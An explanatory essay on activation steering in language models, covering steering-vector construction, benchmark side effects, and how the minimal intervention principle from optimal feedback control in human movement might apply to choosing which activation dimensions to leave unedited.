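# Which internal dimensions should activation steering leave uncorrected? The minimal intervention principle applied to language models

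## Activation steering, side effects and feedback control

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights or the user's prompt. Researchers have used it to make models less toxic, more truthful, and more or less inclined to refuse requests. It takes little compute, and its strength is adjustable, but it also tends to harm other abilities. A model steered away from toxic language may get worse at unrelated exam questions, and researchers usually measure the decline by testing the model after steering it.

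In the study of movement, the minimal intervention principle holds that the best feedback controller corrects only deviations that interfere with the task. Whether this principle usefully applies to editing a language model depends on details of both subjects, starting with what can be edited in the model.

### Layers and the running sum

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, appends it, and the process repeats. Inside the model, each token has a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. The models steered in *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) include Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which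 has 28 layers and activations of 3,584 numbers.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer does not replace the vector that comes into it. It adds to it. An attention step computes something from the current token's vector and those of earlier tokens, and adds the result. A small neural network, the feedforward step, then computes something from the new total and adds that as well:

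activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + feedforward output

Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token.

A steering edit made at layer 10 stays in the residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs, unless a later layer cancels it. Every later attention and feedforward step also takes the edited sum as input, so the outputs of these steps change too, and they may change in ways the editor did not intend.

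### Making a steering vector

The simplest way to make a steering vector uses two prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran the words "Love" and "Hate" separately through a model, recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted those for "Hate" from those for "Love". They multiplied the resulting steering vector by a number that sets its strength and added it to the activations of an ordinary prompt. The model then continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of the older model GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

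"Love" and "Hate" differ in more ways than one, of course, and a single pair carries all of that into the vector. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore used hundreds of varied contrast pairs, which reduces the noise. The result is the difference-in-means vector, the standard tool of the field:

v = (mean activation on prompts that show the behaviour) − (mean activation on prompts that show its opposite)

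and the edit itself is

new activation = old activation + αv

where α is the strength. A negative α suppresses the behaviour. The bare value of α means little, because both steering vectors and activations grow or shrink from layer to layer, so Raj also reports the length of the edit as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer. On that scale 0.20 means an edit one fifth as long as the activation it alters.

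Even with averaging, how well a steering vector works depends on which activations it is computed from. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, kept the injection method fixed and changed only the text and token positions the activations were taken from. Average steering success ranged from about 0.20, with activations averaged over answers that displayed the behaviour, to 0.48, with activations from the last token of a prompt that asked for it. A steering vector is therefore an estimate, and any other difference between the two sets of prompts, such as length, tone or subject, can end up in it along with the behaviour.

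### Side effects and the usual tests

A side effect is any change, harmful or not, in a behaviour or ability other than the target. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, found that weak steering sometimes improves scores it was not meant to affect. Still, most people worry about damage, and studies repeatedly use a handful of tests to check for it.

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from the sciences to the humanities, with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. ARC-Challenge contains science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a scene, GSM8K contains school math word problems, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions.

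Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the tokens in a text. A perplexity of 9 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. Researchers use perplexity in two ways that are easy to confuse. Raj had the steered model predict WikiText-2, a fixed body of Wikipedia text, which tests whether the model can still predict ordinary text. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, had a different model predict what the steered model wrote, which tests whether the writing is still fluent. A model stuck on one phrase can score well on the second test because repetition is easy to predict, so the paper also reports diversity scores (Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3), which give the share of single words, word pairs or word triples in the output that are distinct.

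Skifstad and colleagues applied the method of Turner and colleagues to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, to reduce toxicity. Toxic continuations fell from 4.16% to 1.10%, but MMLU accuracy fell from 54.5% to 35.8%, which removed nearly two thirds of the model's lead over guessing. Turner and colleagues had concluded from a set of general-knowledge completions that their method preserves what a model knows. Dist-2, a measure of diversity, fell only from 0.67 to 0.64, so checking diversity alone would have missed the damage. A rival method, Mean-AcT, reduced toxic continuations to 0.50% and left MMLU at 54.6%, which shows that lowering toxicity did not require the loss in accuracy.

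Steering strengths chosen to preserve performance on some benchmarks can still reduce it on others. Raj chose strengths under a rule meant to cap losses on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag at three percentage points, and then froze them. On fresh questions from the same benchmarks, 44 of 55 settings still met the limit. On two tests the rule did not cover, WikiText-2 perplexity rose by an average of 6.63% and GSM8K accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, and the drop was clear on its own in only 14 of 56 conditions, so the average is more reliable than any single result.

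Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) report the widest count of side effects in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered three models and had another model score the output on 67 behaviours, each on a four-point scale. Steering one behaviour shifted between 22 and 33 others by a statistically significant amount, with a median shift of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering in random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points. Side effects therefore depend on the direction of the edit, so geometry may help predict them.

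Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods and found that more steering generally brought more side effects. No activation steering method beat a well-written prompt on the target behavior without doing more damage elsewhere. This is a poor result for a technique promoted for its precision, although the damage score is an equal-weight average of eleven measures and other weights could be defended.

### The geometry, on squared paper

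If an activation had two numbers instead of thousands, it could be drawn as a point on squared paper. The activation h = (2, 1) would be two squares right of the origin and one up. Its Euclidean length is its straight-line distance from the origin, √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24.

Let v = (0.6, 0.8) be a steering direction, an arrow of length 1 pointing up and to the right. The dot product of v and the point h = (2, 1) multiplies matching entries and adds the results: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. This is how far h lies along the arrow's direction, and Skifstad and colleagues use it to measure how strongly a feature is present. The projection of h onto v is the point at that distance along the arrow's line, (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the arrow.

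The reading stays at 2 however far the point moves along that leftover direction. The directions that have no effect on a reading make up its null space. On squared paper, the null space is a line. For an activation of 4,096 numbers and one reading, it has 4,095 dimensions, so the activation can change in many ways without changing the reading.

Suppose the target reading is 3. Adding v produces it with an edit of length 1. Adding (2.2, −0.4) also produces it, but that edit is v plus two units of null-space movement, so its length is 2.24. Skifstad and colleagues prove that, in general, the shortest edit that produces a given reading, called the minimal-norm edit, is a multiple of v.

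Three more ideas fit on the same sheet.

Suppose we run many ordinary prompts and plot one activation for each in two dimensions. The covariance matrix records how widely the points spread along each axis and how the two coordinates vary together. If the points form a long, thin cloud, a step along its length lands among activations that the model produces all the time, while a step of the same size across it may land among activations that the model hardly ever produces.

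The next layer is nonlinear, but close to h it is nearly linear. The Jacobian at h is the matrix that maps a small step from h to the resulting change in the layer's output. For example, it might double steps to the right and shrink steps upward to a tenth of their size.

A quadratic cost is a penalty that grows with the square of a deviation. For example, the penalty for moving a units right and b units up might be 9a² + b². Moving one unit right then gives a penalty of 9, one unit up gives 1, and two units up gives 4. Plotted as height above the plane, the penalty forms a bowl. If the bowl is round, the penalty is the same in every direction and equals squared Euclidean length times a constant. If the bowl is stretched, a point can move far in some directions with little penalty.

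### An arm reaching for a cup

A controller is anything that sends commands to a system to achieve a goal. When a person reaches for a cup, the system is the arm and the commands go to the muscles.

An open-loop controller works out all its commands before the movement starts and doesn't change them afterward. If somebody knocks the elbow during a reach, the hand misses. A feedback controller keeps checking where the arm is and adjusts the next command accordingly. The nervous system has to do this with slow and noisy sensory signals, so researchers think it combines them with a prediction of where the arm should be by now (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025, *Embodied sensorimotor control*).

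The arm in the cup example has more joint angles than it needs to position the hand. *Human arm redundancy* (Barliya, Krausz and colleagues, 2024) describes a simplified arm with five joint angles, three at the shoulder and two at the forearm, while the hand's position takes only three coordinates. Many combinations of angles therefore put the hand in the same place, as anyone can check by resting a fingertip on a table and raising and lowering the elbow. Similarly, different patterns of muscle activity can hold the same posture, and different patterns of nerve activity can drive the same muscles. The Soviet neurophysiologist Nikolai Bernstein made how the nervous system settles on one of these options the central problem of the field.

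Bernstein also noticed that when a blacksmith swings a hammer, its path varies less from swing to swing than the blacksmith's posture does. *A process account of the uncontrolled manifold structure of joint space variance* acknowledges flaws in the original report, but the observation has endured. It suggests that the nervous system regulates the hammer's path and tolerates some variation in the elbow.

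Optimal control theory uses a cost function to score each possible movement on criteria such as how far the hand ends up from the cup and how much muscular effort it takes. The controller selects the commands with the lowest total cost. When the cost is quadratic and the arm responds linearly to commands, the best command at each moment is a matrix multiplied by the current deviation. Engineers call this controller the linear quadratic regulator.

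In the parallel with steering, joint angles correspond to the numbers in an activation, and the position of the hand corresponds to the reading for the target behaviour. The arm's Jacobian converts small changes in joint angle into small movements of the hand, and elbow movements that leave the hand in place lie in its null space. Adding a fixed steering vector is an open-loop command. In the squared-paper example, it adds v when the reading is 2, as intended, but also when the reading is already 3 and no change is needed. A feedback edit would measure the reading first and add only the amount needed to reach the target.

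Measuring before steering does not by itself prevent side effects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a method that steers only tokens whose honesty reading falls below a threshold. On Llama-3.3-70B, ordinary tokens also fell below the threshold, the method steered them, and MMLU dropped by 16 points.

Minimal intervention is also simpler for an arm reaching for a cup than for a language model. The elbow can move freely because nothing depends on its position. If the forearm also had to balance a tray, the elbow would no longer be free, even with the hand and cup in the same place. An activation may carry many things that later computation depends on, such as the grammar of the sentence, a fact needed four words later, or a running total in a sum. Even the shortest edit that moves the target reading can disrupt one of them.

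Does making the smallest edit that changes the target behaviour protect everything else the model can do? If it does so only under certain conditions, can we learn those conditions from the theory of movement?

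## The minimal intervention principle and why it holds

The theory comes from two papers that Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan wrote in 2002. *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement* gives the mathematics, and *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* applies the theory to a range of human movements.

Earlier theories mostly split a movement into planning, which picked one path for the hand out of the many that would do, and execution, which tracked that path as closely as possible. Todorov and Jordan thought this could not be right. When something disturbs a movement, people tend to reach the goal without returning to their usual path, and their movements, like those of Bernstein's blacksmith, vary most in the details that matter least. A mechanism that only tracks a path can't distinguish the important details from the rest, because a path doesn't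 contain that information.

### What the argument assumes

The task cost depends only on the result of a movement, not on the route taken. For a reach, it could be the squared distance between fingertip and cup when the movement ends.

The effort penalty rises with the square of the commands sent to the muscles, and a weight r sets how much effort counts relative to error. Todorov and Jordan kept r small in their simulations because when r is too large, the best strategy is not to move at all.

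The theory also assumes that noise grows with the size of the command. Todorov (2005) points out in *Stochastic Optimal Control and Estimation Methods Adapted to the Noise Characteristics* that an arm resting on a table does not bounce around, but a moving arm doesn't always go where the person intended. The standard deviation of measured muscle force rises roughly linearly with the average force. Todorov simulated a 10 cm reach with this kind of noise and found that slower reaches ended more accurately, as they do in people. When the noise had a constant size instead, slower reaches ended less accurately.

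Finally, the controller gets feedback during the movement. In many of the 2002 simulations, it received noisy readings of position, velocity and force that were 50 milliseconds old, and it could change its commands until the movement ended. Such feedback is useful when the task allows several solutions, the starting state and the effects of commands are uncertain, and the movement lasts longer than the sensory delay.

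The principle seems almost inevitable, because correcting a deviation that does not affect the task brings no benefit, while the correction takes effort and adds noise, some of which may affect the task. The hard part is defining exactly what "does not affect the task" means.

### Cost-to-go and redundant deviations

Equally good arm postures are easy to define at the end of a reach, because they are the ones that put the fingertip on the target. Midway through the reach, no posture has the fingertip on the target yet, so this definition can't be used to compare postures.

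Todorov and Jordan therefore use the cost-to-go, the expected cost from the present state to the end of the task if control is optimal from now on:

v(t, x) = the lowest expected total cost from time t to the end, starting in state x

The state x includes everything that affects what happens next, such as joint positions, velocities and muscle forces. The minimum is over all feedback rules, so v already accounts for any later corrections.

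Cost-to-go can be very different from the current cost. For example, a motor too weak to lift a pendulum straight up has to swing it backward first, which moves it further from upright but lowers the cost-to-go.

Run the best controller many times and the movements have an average path. Call a departure from it at some moment Δx. The deviation is redundant if it leaves the cost-to-go unchanged:

Δv = v(average state + Δx) − v(average state) = 0

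Nobody planned the average path in this theory. It is simply the average of what the controller did.

### An example with two coordinates

Let the state be two numbers, x1 and x2, and let the task be to make their sum zero with one command to each. The commands u1 and u2 are added to the coordinates, so the total cost is

(x1 + x2 + u1 + u2)² + r(u1² + u2²)

Setting the derivative with respect to each command to zero gives the best controller:

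u1 = u2 = −(x1 + x2)/(2 + r)

The cost-to-go before the command is r(x1 + x2)²/(2 + r), which depends only on the sum. Any deviation that raises one coordinate and lowers the other by the same amount is therefore redundant.

Compare this controller with a tidier one that drives both coordinates to zero, with r = 0.1:

| Starting state | Controller | Command | Final state | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
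| (2, −2) | Best | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | 0 |
| (2, −2) | Both to zero | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) | 0.80 |
| (3, −1) | Best | (−0.95, −0.95) | (2.05, −1.95) | 0.19 |
| (3, −1) | Both to zero | (−3, 1) | (0, 0) | 1.00 |

From (3, −1), the best controller pushes the second coordinate from −1 to −1.95, further from zero. It can do this because the task sets no target for either coordinate on its own. The two commands are also always equal, although nothing in the cost function requires them to match. Movement researchers call such joint action of muscles a synergy, and in this theory synergies result from the optimization without being specified in advance.

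Suppose we add independent noise to each command in the example, with a standard deviation half the size of the command. The expected squared sum then grows by 0.25(u1² + u2²). This has the same form as the effort cost, so the best controller is the same as before with r + 0.25 in place of r. The tidy controller's unnecessary corrections now add error as well as wasting effort. Starting from (2, −2), where the sum was already right, its correction produces an expected squared error of 2 in the sum.

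The effect also appears over many trials in which the coordinates start with independent random values of variance 1 and there is no penalty on effort, so only noise matters. The sum and the difference both start with a variance of 2. The best controller leaves the sum with a variance of about 0.22 and the difference with about 2.2. The tidy controller brings both to 0.50, or to 0.40 at its best setting, which moves each coordinate only 80% of the way to zero. Reducing the harmless variation in the difference therefore leaves nearly twice as much variation in the sum, which is the variation that matters.

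### The general law

Todorov and Jordan prove a version of this for a broad class of systems. The body's dynamics can be nonlinear, but the command u has to enter them linearly, through a matrix B. The noise comes from terms C1u, C2u and so on, which grow in proportion to the command. The cost at each moment is a task term plus ½u'Ru, where R is the effort matrix and the prime mark means transpose, which turns columns into rows.

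Two properties of the cost-to-go then determine the best command. Its gradient, v_x, points in the direction in which v rises fastest. Its Hessian, v_xx, is a matrix that describes how v curves. Leaving out everything the command can't change, the controller has to minimize

u'B'v_x + ½u'Hu, where H = R + C1'v_xxC1 + C2'v_xxC2 + …

The first part is the change in cost-to-go that the push brings about. The second part is the price of pushing, and H combines effort with the expected damage from the noise that the command creates. The minimum is at

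u = −H⁻¹B'v_x

The controller uses the muscles to push the state toward lower cost-to-go, v, with less force where force is penalized more heavily. If v has no slope in any direction the muscles can push, the command is zero.

This law applies to commands that each last an instant. In the two-coordinate example, a single command makes the entire correction and flattens the slope as it acts, which produces the extra 2 in the denominator.

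To connect redundancy with correction, Todorov and Jordan define the corrective action as the dot product of the deviation with the motion that the command causes, with its sign reversed. It is positive when the command pushes back against the deviation. They then approximate both quantities for small deviations from the average path:

Δv ≈ Δx'(v_x + v_xxΔx)

corrective action ≈ Δx'BH⁻¹B'(v_x + v_xxΔx)

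Here v_x and v_xx are evaluated on the average path. Both lines are dot products of the deviation with the same vector, v_x + v_xxΔx, which is the slope of the cost-to-go at the displaced state. The line for the corrective action differs only in its weights, BH⁻¹B', which reflect what the muscles can do and the control cost of doing it. When the shared vector is zero, the formulas give no change in cost-to-go and no correction.

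There is a slip in the expansion, however. The second-order term of a Taylor series carries a factor of one half, and the paper leaves it out. The first line should read

Δv ≈ Δx'(v_x + ½v_xxΔx)

so the two vectors generally do not match. They do line up in special cases, of which the most useful is an average path where v_x = 0. One vector is then exactly half the other. The two-coordinate example is a case of this kind when its average state has a sum of zero.

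During most of a reach, the cost-to-go is still falling along the average path, so the missing factor of ½ matters. Take a single coordinate with cost-to-go v = x² and an average state of 1. If noise moves the state to 0, the cost-to-go falls from 1 to 0, and the controller does nothing because the slope at 0 is zero. The paper's approximation gives a change of 0, but the true change is −1. If noise moves the state to −1 instead, the cost-to-go stays at 1, so the deviation is redundant by definition, yet the controller pushes the state back toward zero.

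A slightly narrower claim still holds. If v is flat along the whole deviation, and B, H and the slope of v in every other direction stay the same, the controller sends the command it would have sent on the average path, with no extra correction. The principle therefore holds in the cases people usually have in mind, such as a raised elbow that makes no difference to the hand.

Todorov and Jordan also conclude that the controller resists deviations toward higher-cost states and magnifies deviations toward lower-cost ones. This is a tendency, and individual deviations can break it when the effort weights differ. Suppose the state again starts at (3, −1), but effort now has a weight of 1 on the first coordinate and 0.1 on the second. The best controller mostly changes the second coordinate and ends at about (2.83, −2.67). This correction makes the sum nearly right but moves the state further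 from its average at the origin, from 3.2 units away to 3.9.

### Simulated movements

The derivation applies to small deviations and does not show how widely the states will vary under the controller. Todorov and Jordan therefore generated 100 random control problems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and noise that grew with the command, and ran each for 50 time steps. At every step, they tried 100 deviations in random directions, scaled to the typical spread of the states, and calculated how much each would change the cost-to-go and how strongly the controller would act against it.

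The two were positively correlated at every step. The states also varied less in directions where the task cost was larger, as the principle predicts.

A further result concerns the link between the cost-to-go and the task cost itself. In these linear problems the cost-to-go is a quadratic bowl whose shape S follows from the rule

S now = Q now + A'(S at the next step)(A − BL)

where Q is the task cost, A describes how the state evolves without commands, and L is the matrix that turns the estimated state into a command. A direction with no task cost now can still be expensive if the dynamics turn it into an error later. In the random problems the bowl and the present task cost had similar shapes. This may owe something to the choice of problems, since the authors required passive dynamics in which deviations die away. A system that amplifies small deviations could have a cost-to-go that looks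 quite unlike its present cost.

In the version of the Difference task simulated in *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination*, two 1 kg masses start 20 cm apart on a line and have to stop at the same place, wherever that is. The movement takes half a second. The masses always stopped close together, but the meeting point varied considerably from trial to trial.

In the Sum task, the masses start together and have to stop with their midpoint at zero. The cloud of final positions rotated to match this goal. The masses could end up some distance apart, as long as one was about as far to the left of zero as the other was to the right. The simulated bodies were the same in both tasks, so the change in goal caused the change in the pattern.

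In the via-point task, a single mass moving on a plane must pass through two intermediate targets and stop at a third, tracing an S. Its path varied least at the targets. When Todorov and Jordan made one of the intermediate targets smaller, by giving errors there more weight, the variation at that target shrank. A deviation between targets matters little if there is time to correct it before the next target.

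These simulations show that the principle holds in whole movements with delayed feedback. They use the same premises as the derivation, so they can't show that human muscles work this way.

### The price of following a reference path

Todorov and Jordan prove that the older method, which finds a good path and then penalizes every departure from it, generally performs worse on the original task.

The proof is geometric. Each of several component costs has a weight, and for every choice of weights, the best controller achieves some expected value of each cost. These values are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible weights form a surface. No controller can achieve a lower weighted total than the best one for those weights, so the whole surface lies on one side of the plane through each point perpendicular to its weight vector. When the weights change, the expected costs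 therefore move in an opposing direction. If the weight on the original cost falls relative to all the others, that cost's expected value rises.

The same conclusion follows from two inequalities. Let J be the expected original cost and D the expected penalty for leaving the reference path. Controller a minimizes J + λD, and controller b minimizes J + μD, where μ is larger than λ. Each is best on its own total, so

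J(a) + λD(a) ≤ J(b) + λD(b)

J(b) + μD(b) ≤ J(a) + μD(a)

Adding these and canceling gives D(b) ≤ D(a), so the heavier penalty keeps the movement at least as close to the path. Substituting this into the first line gives J(a) ≤ J(b), so the original cost is at least as high. It is strictly higher if the best controller is unique and changes.

If the state in the two-coordinate example starts at (2, −2) and r = 0.1, adding a penalty of λ(x1² + x2²) on the final state raises the original cost from 0 to 0.2 when λ = 0.1 and to 0.66 when λ = 1. As λ grows, this cost approaches 0.8, the cost of the tidy controller.

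This result holds however good the reference path is. For a simulated throw, Todorov and Jordan took the best controller's average path and built a second controller to track ten points along it. Even this ideal average path is wrong to enforce on each throw, because the hand starts in a slightly different place every time. Liu and Todorov (2007), in *Evidence for the Flexible Sensorimotor Strategies Predicted by Optimal Feedback Control*, state more generally that choosing desired values for anything the task leaves open is suboptimal, however one chooses them.

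The theorem has two limits. If the original cost combines several terms, such as error and effort, the theorem guarantees only that the combined cost rises. Error could fall while effort rises by more. The theorem also covers only the costs that someone has listed. Suppose the forearm is balancing a tray that the task cost leaves out. A penalty for leaving the usual path might then save the tray but make the reach somewhat worse. This matters for steering because nobody can list every ability a model has. Keeping activations near their usual values might protect unlisted abilities, and the theorem does not rule this out.

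### When a premise fails

The most important case is a controller with no effort cost and no control-dependent noise. In the two-coordinate example, any pair of commands that cancels the sum is then optimal. From (2, −2), the controller can do nothing, send (−2, 2), or send (1000, −1000), and the cost is zero each time. Correcting the redundant deviation therefore neither raises nor lowers the cost. In the general law, H is zero and has no inverse, so the formula no longer determines a command.

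A tiny effort penalty restores a unique answer, but violating the principle then adds very little to the total penalty. Driving (2, −2) to zero adds 8r, which is 0.8 when r = 0.1 and only 0.008 when r = 0.001. The principle therefore matters in proportion to the penalty on acting. Adding a vector to an activation takes no muscular effort and introduces no noise, so the principle is useful in steering only if side effects act as that penalty.

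Either premise is enough on its own. If effort is penalized but noise is constant, the best controller is the ordinary linear quadratic regulator, the type of controller that Skifstad and colleagues apply to language models. In the example, it still leaves (2, −2) uncorrected. *A computational theory for the production of limb movements* (2021) says that noise that grows with the command plays a central role in how the theory produces the principle. That may be right for muscles, but the principle can be derived without such noise.

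Todorov reports that in simulations the effect depends on the noise level and shrinks as the effort penalty r rises. The example suggests that this is because a controller that barely corrects anything treats relevant and irrelevant deviations much the same. The best controller leaves about 5% of an error in the sum when r = 0.1, and half of it when r = 2.

Noise contributes to the argument only if it pushes the command into other directions. If it only stretched or shrank the whole command, (−2, 2) might become (−2.2, 2.2), and the sum would still be zero. In the general law, noise adds to H only to the extent that it falls in a direction where the cost-to-go curves. Todorov and Jordan used noise of equal size in every direction in their two-dimensional simulations. Liu and Todorov later used noise of 15% along the command and 5% across it, because the muscles pulling in the direction of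 the net muscle force are more active.

If every dimension affects performance on the task, the principle still holds, but there is nothing to leave uncorrected. With a task cost of x1² + x2², for example, both coordinates matter, so the best controller corrects both. Likewise, a dancer who has to follow exact choreography must correct any departure from it.

Without feedback, a controller can't distinguish (2, −2) from (3, −1), so it sends the same command for both. But it can still prepare for disturbances. *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning* (Berret and Jean, 2020) argues that the brain plans joint stiffness as well as force before a movement starts. Tensing opposing muscles can make a joint four to seven times stiffer, and part of that stiffness comes from the muscles themselves and needs no sensing. Berret and Jean still rely on feedback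 to explain how people correct large disturbances in a way that suits the task.

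## How well the principle describes muscles and neurons

Todorov and Jordan proved their result for an ideal controller. To test whether people and animals behave like one, researchers mostly have them repeat a movement many times and study how the repetitions differ. If a controller corrects only what affects the task, its movements should vary considerably less in ways that affect the task than in ways that don't.

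### Splitting the variance

The usual test is uncontrolled manifold analysis, which John Scholz and Gregor Schöner introduced in 1999. It starts from a guess about what the nervous system controls, such as the position of the hand. The postures that put the hand in the same place form the uncontrolled manifold. Near the average posture, the null space of the arm's Jacobian approximates this manifold.

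The researcher splits each repetition's deviation from the average posture into a part in the null space and a part at right angles to it. Mangalam and Stergiou (2026), in *Same geometry, different dynamics*, give the variance of each part as

V_UCM = (sum of squared null-space parts) / (repetitions × null-space dimensions)

V_ORT = (sum of squared remaining parts) / (repetitions × remaining dimensions)

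Dividing by the number of dimensions makes the comparison fair, since six dimensions have more total variance than two when the spread is the same in each. A ratio V_UCM/V_ORT above 1 counts as evidence that the nervous system stabilizes the guessed variable. In the two-coordinate example with noise and no effort penalty, the ratio would be about 10 for the best controller and 1 for the tidy controller, which drives both coordinates to zero.

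Scholz and Schöner tested the method by having nine people stand up from a chair normally, in stiff ski boots and on a narrow block. They described the body by the angles of eight segments and asked whether people control their center of mass. Variance per dimension was larger in the null space than outside it in every condition and at every stage they analyzed (p < 0.0001). The ratio between the two was generally more than twice as large for the center of mass as for the head or the hand, which makes sense because people need to keep their balance as they stand up.

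Once people had left the seat, their joint angles varied more in the direction that changed head height than in the directions that didn't. Yet head height varied about as little as the head's horizontal position, because the joints were by then nearly straight and even fairly large changes in their angles barely raised or lowered the head. The ratio measures only how much the joint angles vary, which can be a lot even when the effect on head height is small.

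The ratio also depends on how the researcher measures the body. *Coordinate Dependence of Variability Analysis* raises this objection against the whole family of methods. In the two-coordinate example, recording the second coordinate in units half the size doubles all its values. This raises the tidy controller's score from 1 to about 2.1, so the same movements now look like evidence of selective control.

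Even with suitable units, the ratio does not depend on the order in which deviations occur. Mangalam and Stergiou simulated 200 trials of a three-joint arm with white noise, in which each moment is independent of the last, and 200 with pink noise, in which deviations persist. With the overall spread of the joint angles matched, the ratios were statistically indistinguishable, although measures of persistence differed widely. So although the minimal intervention principle predicts a high ratio, a system that corrects nothing could also produce one.

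### Drift along a thin target

A more direct test is to track whether people correct a deviation from one movement to the next. Van Beers, Brenner and Smeets (2013), in *Random walk of motor planning in task-irrelevant dimensions*, had six people reach for thin lines 6 cm long, 200 times for each line, without seeing their hand. After each reach, people saw where they had ended up and received points for being close to the line, regardless of where along it they landed.

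Lag-1 autocorrelation measured how strongly each endpoint correlated with the next. A value near zero means that one endpoint doesn't help predict the next, and a high value means that the endpoint drifts slowly. For a line pointing away from the starting position, the autocorrelation averaged 0.54 along the line and 0.03 across it.

A simple model accounts for the difference:

next aim = last aim − B × last error + planning noise

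Noise enters both across and along the line. B is large enough to remove the drift across the line but close to zero along it, so noise accumulates in that direction and the aim wanders. Van Beers and colleagues concluded that minimal intervention holds between movements as well as within them.

With B at zero, the model predicts an autocorrelation of about 0.80, well above the observed average. Much of the gap seems to come from people who drifted toward an end of the line and turned back. Autocorrelation was lower in people who more often landed within a centimeter of an end (r = −0.83). This fits the theory, because near an end a little more drift would make them miss the target.

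Results from an arc-shaped target fit the principle less well. Many people kept aiming near the middle of the arc, although they had no obvious reason to, and their drift along it was much weaker. Large shifts of gaze gave an intermediate result. The sum of the eye and head angles, which determines where a person looks, had an autocorrelation close to zero, while the difference between the angles had an autocorrelation of 0.23. Van Beers and colleagues point out that some combinations of eye and head movement take less effort or give a steadier gaze, so the difference is not entirely irrelevant.

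Reward may also drive some of this drift. Roth, Buggeln and colleagues (2024), in *Roles and interplay of reinforcement-based and error-based processes during reaching and gait*, asked 36 young adults to stop their unseen hand inside a long rectangle. In one condition, a hit earned a pleasant sound and a small payment, and a miss earned nothing. In the other, a cursor showed where the hand had stopped. Endpoints drifted more along the rectangle with rewards than with the cursor. Roth and colleagues propose that a miss makes the next reach more variable, and that if that reach succeeds, the aim moves toward it. On this account, the nervous system produces the drift by exploring the target.

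The comparison of feedback can't establish this by itself, because people who never see where their hand stopped have less information for correcting a drift. Roth and colleagues obtained better evidence by testing 10 people with Parkinson's disease, which damages brain circuits involved in learning from reward, and 12 people of similar age without it. The Parkinson's group drifted less with the same reward feedback (p = 0.016), but the groups did not differ detectably with the cursor. The samples are small, and the expected difference did not appear when people received both kinds of feedback. Still, the Parkinson's group's smaller drift with reward feedback is hard to explain if drift is only uncorrected noise.

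Failure can also increase variation that has nothing to do with the failure. In van der Kooij, van Mastrigt and Cashaback (2023), *Failure induces task-irrelevant exploration during a stencil task*, people rubbed out targets on a tablet and succeeded if they pressed with the right force. Their stroke pattern did not affect success. After failures, they changed both their force and their stroke pattern more.

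None of this contradicts the principle outright, because the principle concerns corrections, not exploration. But it does mean that variation in a redundant direction isn't necessarily leftover noise and may be useful in later tasks. In *Can moving in a redundant workspace accelerate motor adaptation?* (Esfandiari, Razavizadeh and Stenner, 2022), 33 people practiced on arcs, which leave the direction of a reach free, or on lines, which leave its length free. Afterward, they adapted more to disturbances in whichever dimension had been free, though the effect was prominent in only part of the workspace.

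### Habits and caution

The theory fits less well when the body changes. An ideal controller should then work out new commands that use a weak or noisy muscle less.

De Rugy, Loeb and Carroll, in *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal*, tested this by computing wrist forces in real time from the electrical activity of people's muscles. This let them simulate paralysis in a healthy muscle. People responded by working all their muscles harder, including those that didn't help. When the simulation made one muscle unusually noisy, people kept using it. They also kept their habitual patterns when the mechanics of the real limb changed.

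Loeb (2021), in *Learning to Use Muscles*, offers the explanation that people find good-enough movements by trial and error from infancy onward, store them, and later recall or blend them. Training can reshape these habits, but people don't compute an optimal solution for each new situation.

This is strong evidence against the idea that the nervous system reoptimizes whenever the body changes. It is weaker evidence against minimal intervention, because a habit can correct some errors and ignore others. Someone who always uses the same muscles to steady the hand may still ignore the elbow. Cashaback, McGregor and Gribble (2015), in *The human motor system alters its reaching movement plan*, come closer to a direct counterexample. They found that people change their planned reach in response to forces that are irrelevant to the task, although the principle predicts that people would ignore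 such forces.

Caution could explain some apparently needless corrections. Suppose the task depends on x1 + kx2 and the controller doesn't know k exactly, but expects it to be 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected squared error is then

(x1 + x2)² + 0.25x2²

The penalty for the state (2, −2) rises from 0 to 1, and the best controller partly corrects it. The deviation was redundant only while the controller had no uncertainty about how the coordinates combined.

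Engineers have a stricter approach called robust control, which prepares for the worst disturbance instead of the average one and generally calls for stronger corrections. If a direction certainly has no effect, however, even the worst disturbance along it does no harm, so a robust controller doesn't need to correct it. Uncertainty about which directions matter does undermine the principle, and there is plenty of it when editing a language model.

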